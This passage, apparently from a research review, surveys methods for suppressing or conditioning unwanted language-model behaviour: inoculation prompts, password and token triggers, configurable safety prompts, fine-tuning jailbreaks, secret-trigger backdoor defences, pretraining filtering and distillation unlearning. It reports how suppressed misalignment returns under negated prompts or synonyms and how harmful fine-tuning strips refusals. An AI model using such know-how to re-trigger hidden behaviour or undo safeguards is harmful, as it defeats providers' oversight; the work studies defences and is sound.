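After inoculation, a developer can also try to stop the prefix from triggering the behaviour. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the model first answers questions without the inoculation prompt. The experimenters then restore the prompt and train the model to give the same answers. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* reports that this method takes few resources and is effective at reducing the remaining misalignment. The better it works, the less the result resembles conditional training, because the prefix no longer brings the behaviour back.

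### What makes a prefix a sharp boundary?

*Don't Inoculate Everything* tested whether adding a password to the inoculation prompt gives a sharper boundary around the behaviour. Examples with the bad behaviour had the right password, while clean examples had a wrong one or none. The right password brought out far more of the unwanted trait than any tested variant without it. A single rare token gave a cleaner separation than a random string of several tokens. A reserved token, which no user can type and which has no ordinary meaning, worked about as well as a rare one.

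But in some setups, the right password brought out part of the unwanted trait even under a neutral prompt, so the model had not learned a strict rule requiring both the password and the inoculation prompt. This wouldn't matter much if the operator could always block the password. All these passwords also came with contrasting examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a special token is enough by itself.

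Other evidence suggests that the behaviour can appear without its exact prefix. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used an invented token, which had no ordinary meaning before training, in several differently worded prompts. The models often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was negated or when the token was replaced with English synonyms they had suggested. The strength of these effects varied widely between training runs. During training, the models had apparently connected the token with ordinary words, which could then trigger the behaviour.

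Contrasting examples have the strongest experimental support. In stratified inoculation, they reduced leakage even when only the prompts on the training examples changed. Varying the prompts on clean examples also helps, because it shows the model many contexts in which the behaviour should be absent. But Riché and Warncke found that varying the wording of the request for the behaviour can bring the behaviour back.

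Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring the suppressed behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal state just before it answers under a test prompt with its state under the inoculation prompt. It reports that the more similar the two states are, the more likely the behaviour is to return. This could explain why a negated prompt can act as a trigger, since "never be rude to the customer" may put the model in a state close to the one produced by "be rude to the customer". A developer could use the measure to choose which prompts to test first, but it would only rank prompts that somebody had already thought of.

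Other ideas about what makes the boundary sharp are still conjecture. The second Hitler prompt may have worked better because it was more specific, but two prompts are too few to establish a rule. Labels in pretraining might give a sharper boundary than a prompt added in fine-tuning, because the model sees both labels in a wide variety of contexts. The pretraining experiments didn't test this with negated labels, near-synonyms or other prompts that resemble the "bad" token without containing it.

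## What happens after further training, or when users can set the prefix?

However sharp the boundary around a behaviour is, a control prefix helps only while somebody trustworthy decides what goes before the model's output. Further training can also undo what earlier training achieved, with or without a prefix. What a developer can promise therefore depends on how people get access to the model:

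- With a hosted model whose operator writes the prefix, customers send text and receive text.
- With a hosted model that customers may fine-tune, they also upload training data, but the provider still runs the training and the finished model.
- With public weights, anyone can download the model, choose every token it reads and train it further.

### When the operator writes the prefix

The operator of a hosted model can put a "good" token before every reply, block the "bad" token, and reserve both so that no customer can type them. Korbak and colleagues measured their low toxicity scores under these conditions. Conditional training can then keep the leak rate low if the labels were accurate and the conversation stays within contexts where the model saw enough good examples. Unconditional suppression can keep the rate low without a prefix, so a software bug that drops the prefix does no harm,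 though neither method is certain to prevent every leak.

Some customers need a behaviour that others must never see. For example, if a developer permanently removes a model's ability to write a convincing murderer, a crime novelist needs a different model.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to serve such different customers. Their control prefix is a "safety config" in the system prompt that describes in plain English what the model may and may not write. A config for a game developer allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Another, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. Given that config and a request for a story about someone opening a bar, the model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

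The researchers paired each training request with several configs, some that made it acceptable and some that did not. They scored answers with a small penalty for risky content that the config allowed, a larger one for not addressing the request, and the largest for content that the config forbade. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers, first with fine-tuning on the better answers, then with DPO. Like the clean examples in stratified inoculation, these pairs give the model examples of when a behaviour should not appear.

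The table gives results on 3,200 test requests, with another language model as the judge. The new configs covered weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Helpful and allowed, familiar configs | Helpful but forbidden, familiar configs | Helpful and allowed, new configs | Helpful but forbidden, new configs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, given the config and five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
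| After fine-tuning only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Under familiar configs, the full training nearly doubled the share of useful, permitted answers, but it also almost tripled the share of forbidden ones. The original model gave fewer forbidden answers partly because it refused so many requests. These figures are shares of all requests, including those for permitted content, so they understate how often the model produces forbidden content when asked for it. When the trained model also checked its own answers, forbidden ones fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but useful ones fell from 52.0% to 45.5%.

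Human graders also reviewed answers to a separate set of 200 requests written by specialists. They judged 77% of the answers helpful and allowed, and 8% helpful but forbidden. Mistakes were especially common when the config allowed only part of a request.

When a config forbade all the relevant content, the trained model was more likely to produce the kinds it had practised than the kinds the researchers had kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between control and leaks. If they are right, conditional training may make a model more likely to produce a behaviour when the config forbids it.

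In the proposed arrangement, only authorised people at the customer's company, such as its safety experts, can propose a config. The provider reviews and edits it, then supplies an interface with the approved version built in. End users never get direct access to the controllable model, because a malicious user could give it an unsuitable config. Safety therefore depends on the review as well as the training.

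Users can also type a plain-English config themselves, unlike a reserved token. Developers can train models to give system prompts priority over users' messages, which Zhang and colleagues expect to help against unauthorised changes. But such training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a detailed config. GPT-4o mini, which they believe had this training, scored worse when they added configs to its prompt.

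### When customers can fine-tune

A provider that offers fine-tuning still controls the prefix, but the customer's data can change how the model responds to it. A small amount of harmful data can undo much of a chat model's safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. Maini and colleagues saw this weakening when they fine-tuned their models on mathematics.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, looked for a way to keep a model safe when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on school maths problems, then tested it on 400 harmful requests. At each stage, they either included or left out a standard safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, respectful and honest. A request counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the model's answer at the top of a five-point harmfulness scale.

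| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful requests that succeeded | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.75% | 20.32% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.59% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% |

The best approach here was to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it afterwards, which kept most of the gain in maths. Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning was less safe than never using it. Most developers would probably use the same prompt throughout, since a model tends to do best on inputs that resemble its training data.

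The result looks like conditionalization. Fine-tuning on maths weakened the model's refusals, and the weakness became partly tied to the prompt used with the maths problems. A safety prompt not used in the fine-tuning kept most of its effect. But changing the prompt isn't enough by itself. When Lyu and colleagues tested the model fine-tuned without the safety prompt in a third format, which contained no safety instruction, 20.50% of harmful requests succeeded.

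The same approach worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but less completely. The fine-tuned model complied with 27.00% of harmful requests when the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use, compared with 4.50% when the researchers added it only in use. Even the lower rate was above the 0.75% measured with the safety prompt before fine-tuning. Experiments with a Mistral model and with other training data showed the same general pattern.

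A provider could also mix safety examples into the customer's data, which is closer to unconditional suppression. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies. This almost eliminated harmful answers to similar requests, but worked less well on 100 harmful requests in a very different style. When the safety prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use, the examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to those 100 requests from 38% to 12%. When the prompt was present only during use, the rate was 5% without the examples and 4% with them. Adding the prompt only during use therefore seems to have generalised better than adding the examples, although one set of 100 unusual requests is limited evidence.

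Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, considered customers who upload harmful data on purpose. Their method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to respond in a special way to a hidden trigger. Here, the provider hides the trigger and ties it to safe answers:

1. The provider generates a secret string of 150 random tokens.
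2. It puts the string before a few safety examples and adds these to the customer's data, which it leaves unchanged.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the mixture.
4. In use, it puts the string before every system prompt, out of the customer's sight.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and added 11 safety examples. The table shows how many harmful questions the models answered without a recognised refusal phrase.

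| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before harmful fine-tuning | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| After it, with no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| With 11 examples tied to the secret prefix | 3.64% | 14.91% |

For Llama 2, the secret prefix almost restored the original rate. When the researchers left the prefix out at inference, the rate rose to 26.18%, which shows how much of the protection depended on it. That was still lower than the rate for the model trained on ordinary safety examples, so training with the prefix had not made the model less safe when the prefix was absent. Adding the prefix at inference to the model trained on ordinary safety examples hardly helped, so the effect came from the training, not the prefix itself.

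Random strings worked better than meaningful ones. With two ordinary safety prompts in place of the random string, the rates were 7.64% and 7.27%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random tokens are easier for the model to pick out as a trigger. Random strings are also harder for customers to guess, and a customer who knew the string could try to break its link with safe answers.

Customers with a legitimate task would upload mostly useful data. When the researchers combined the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the rate was 72.00% with no defence, 22.55% with ordinary safety examples and 10.55% with the secret prefix. A model fine-tuned on the summaries alone had a rate of 6.55%. The defence reduced the quality of the summaries only slightly.

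Both papers date from February 2024 and used models that are now old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The dependence on prompts has held up better, since Riché and Warncke, and Dubiński and colleagues, found it in 2026 in newer models with other kinds of data. Their work also suggests that a prompt closely resembling the customer's data might bring out harmful behaviour that a general set of harmful questions misses.

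In this setting, conditional training, unlike ordinary suppression, gives the provider a prefix that never appears in the customer's data. The provider can promise safer answers only as long as it adds that prefix every time and, in the secret version, keeps it secret.

### When anyone can download the weights

Someone who has the weights can put the "bad" token before any prompt or stop blocking it, and the developer can't recall their copy. A trained-in switch therefore gives no protection against them, and the more reliably it works, the more useful the model is to anyone who wants the bad behaviour.

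Unconditional suppression leaves no prefix that users can set to bring the behaviour back, but most forms of it are easy to reverse with further training. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing methods of making models resist tampering. At best, suppression can make the behaviour hard to restore.

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether filtering the pretraining data makes it harder for further training to give a model dangerous abilities. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To avoid testing dangerous abilities directly, they used multiple-choice questions on related biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions,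 with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

The filtered models substantially resisted learning the filtered-out knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't teach these models any of that knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted text. Filtering would therefore also suit a provider whose customers fine-tune on harmless data.

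This is still a small amount of training, roughly one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than more training steps, since the dataset they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how well that figure reflects how hard it is to assemble genuinely dangerous data.

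Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences that the researchers tried withstood every attack. In a hosted model, the ability to use supplied information could be useful. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could give the model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. Its ability to use that knowledge would then be conditional, as with a control prefix, but the switch would be outside the weights.

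The results may not extend to insults. The researchers examined filtered models from Maini and colleagues' study of harmful text and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity.

### Training a fresh model on a suppressed one

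A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data might try to remove an ability afterwards. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why good behaviour alone is poor evidence that the removal worked. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two matched almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

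By contrast, a new network with random weights, trained to copy the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The new network had never had any ability in Korean, and the outputs it trained on didn't supply that ability.

To remove an unwanted ability, Lee and colleagues first suppressed it with ordinary methods, then trained a new network of the same design to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Retraining the unwanted ability into the new network was always harder than retraining it into the suppressed model. In some cases the new network was nearly as resistant as a model whose pretraining data had never contained the unwanted material. The results were worse when the initial suppression had damaged useful abilities or left more of the unwanted one.

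Training a network from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper version that only partly erases the old weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the suppressed model's weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. The value of $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which leaves the old weights unchanged, to 1, which removes them entirely. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. A larger $\alpha$ makes the suppressed ability harder to restore but requires more training to repair the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

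These were small models with artificial tasks. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied the version that needs less compute to Google's Gemma 2 2B, to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. The knowledge became harder to restore, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think they did too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

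Their results support Dearnaley's suggestion that a developer with a tagged model should publish only a second model, which imitates the first with its "criminality" tag off. They also suggest that the second model should start from random or heavily damaged weights. If the developer instead fine-tuned a copy of the first model to behave as though the tag were off, the copy might pass every test and still relearn the tagged behaviour quickly.

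The proposal has two weaknesses that distillation can't fix. The second model would learn from whatever the first one writes with the tag off, including any criminal content the labeller missed. Criminality is also partly a propensity, which may be much easier to relearn than Korean. Lee and colleagues suppressed their models with other methods, so their experiments don't show how well a blocked tag would work as the first step.

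Dearnaley accepted that the second model would be bad at writing crime fiction. A developer could publish the second model anyway and keep the tagged original on its own servers, where novelists could use it with a config the developer had approved.
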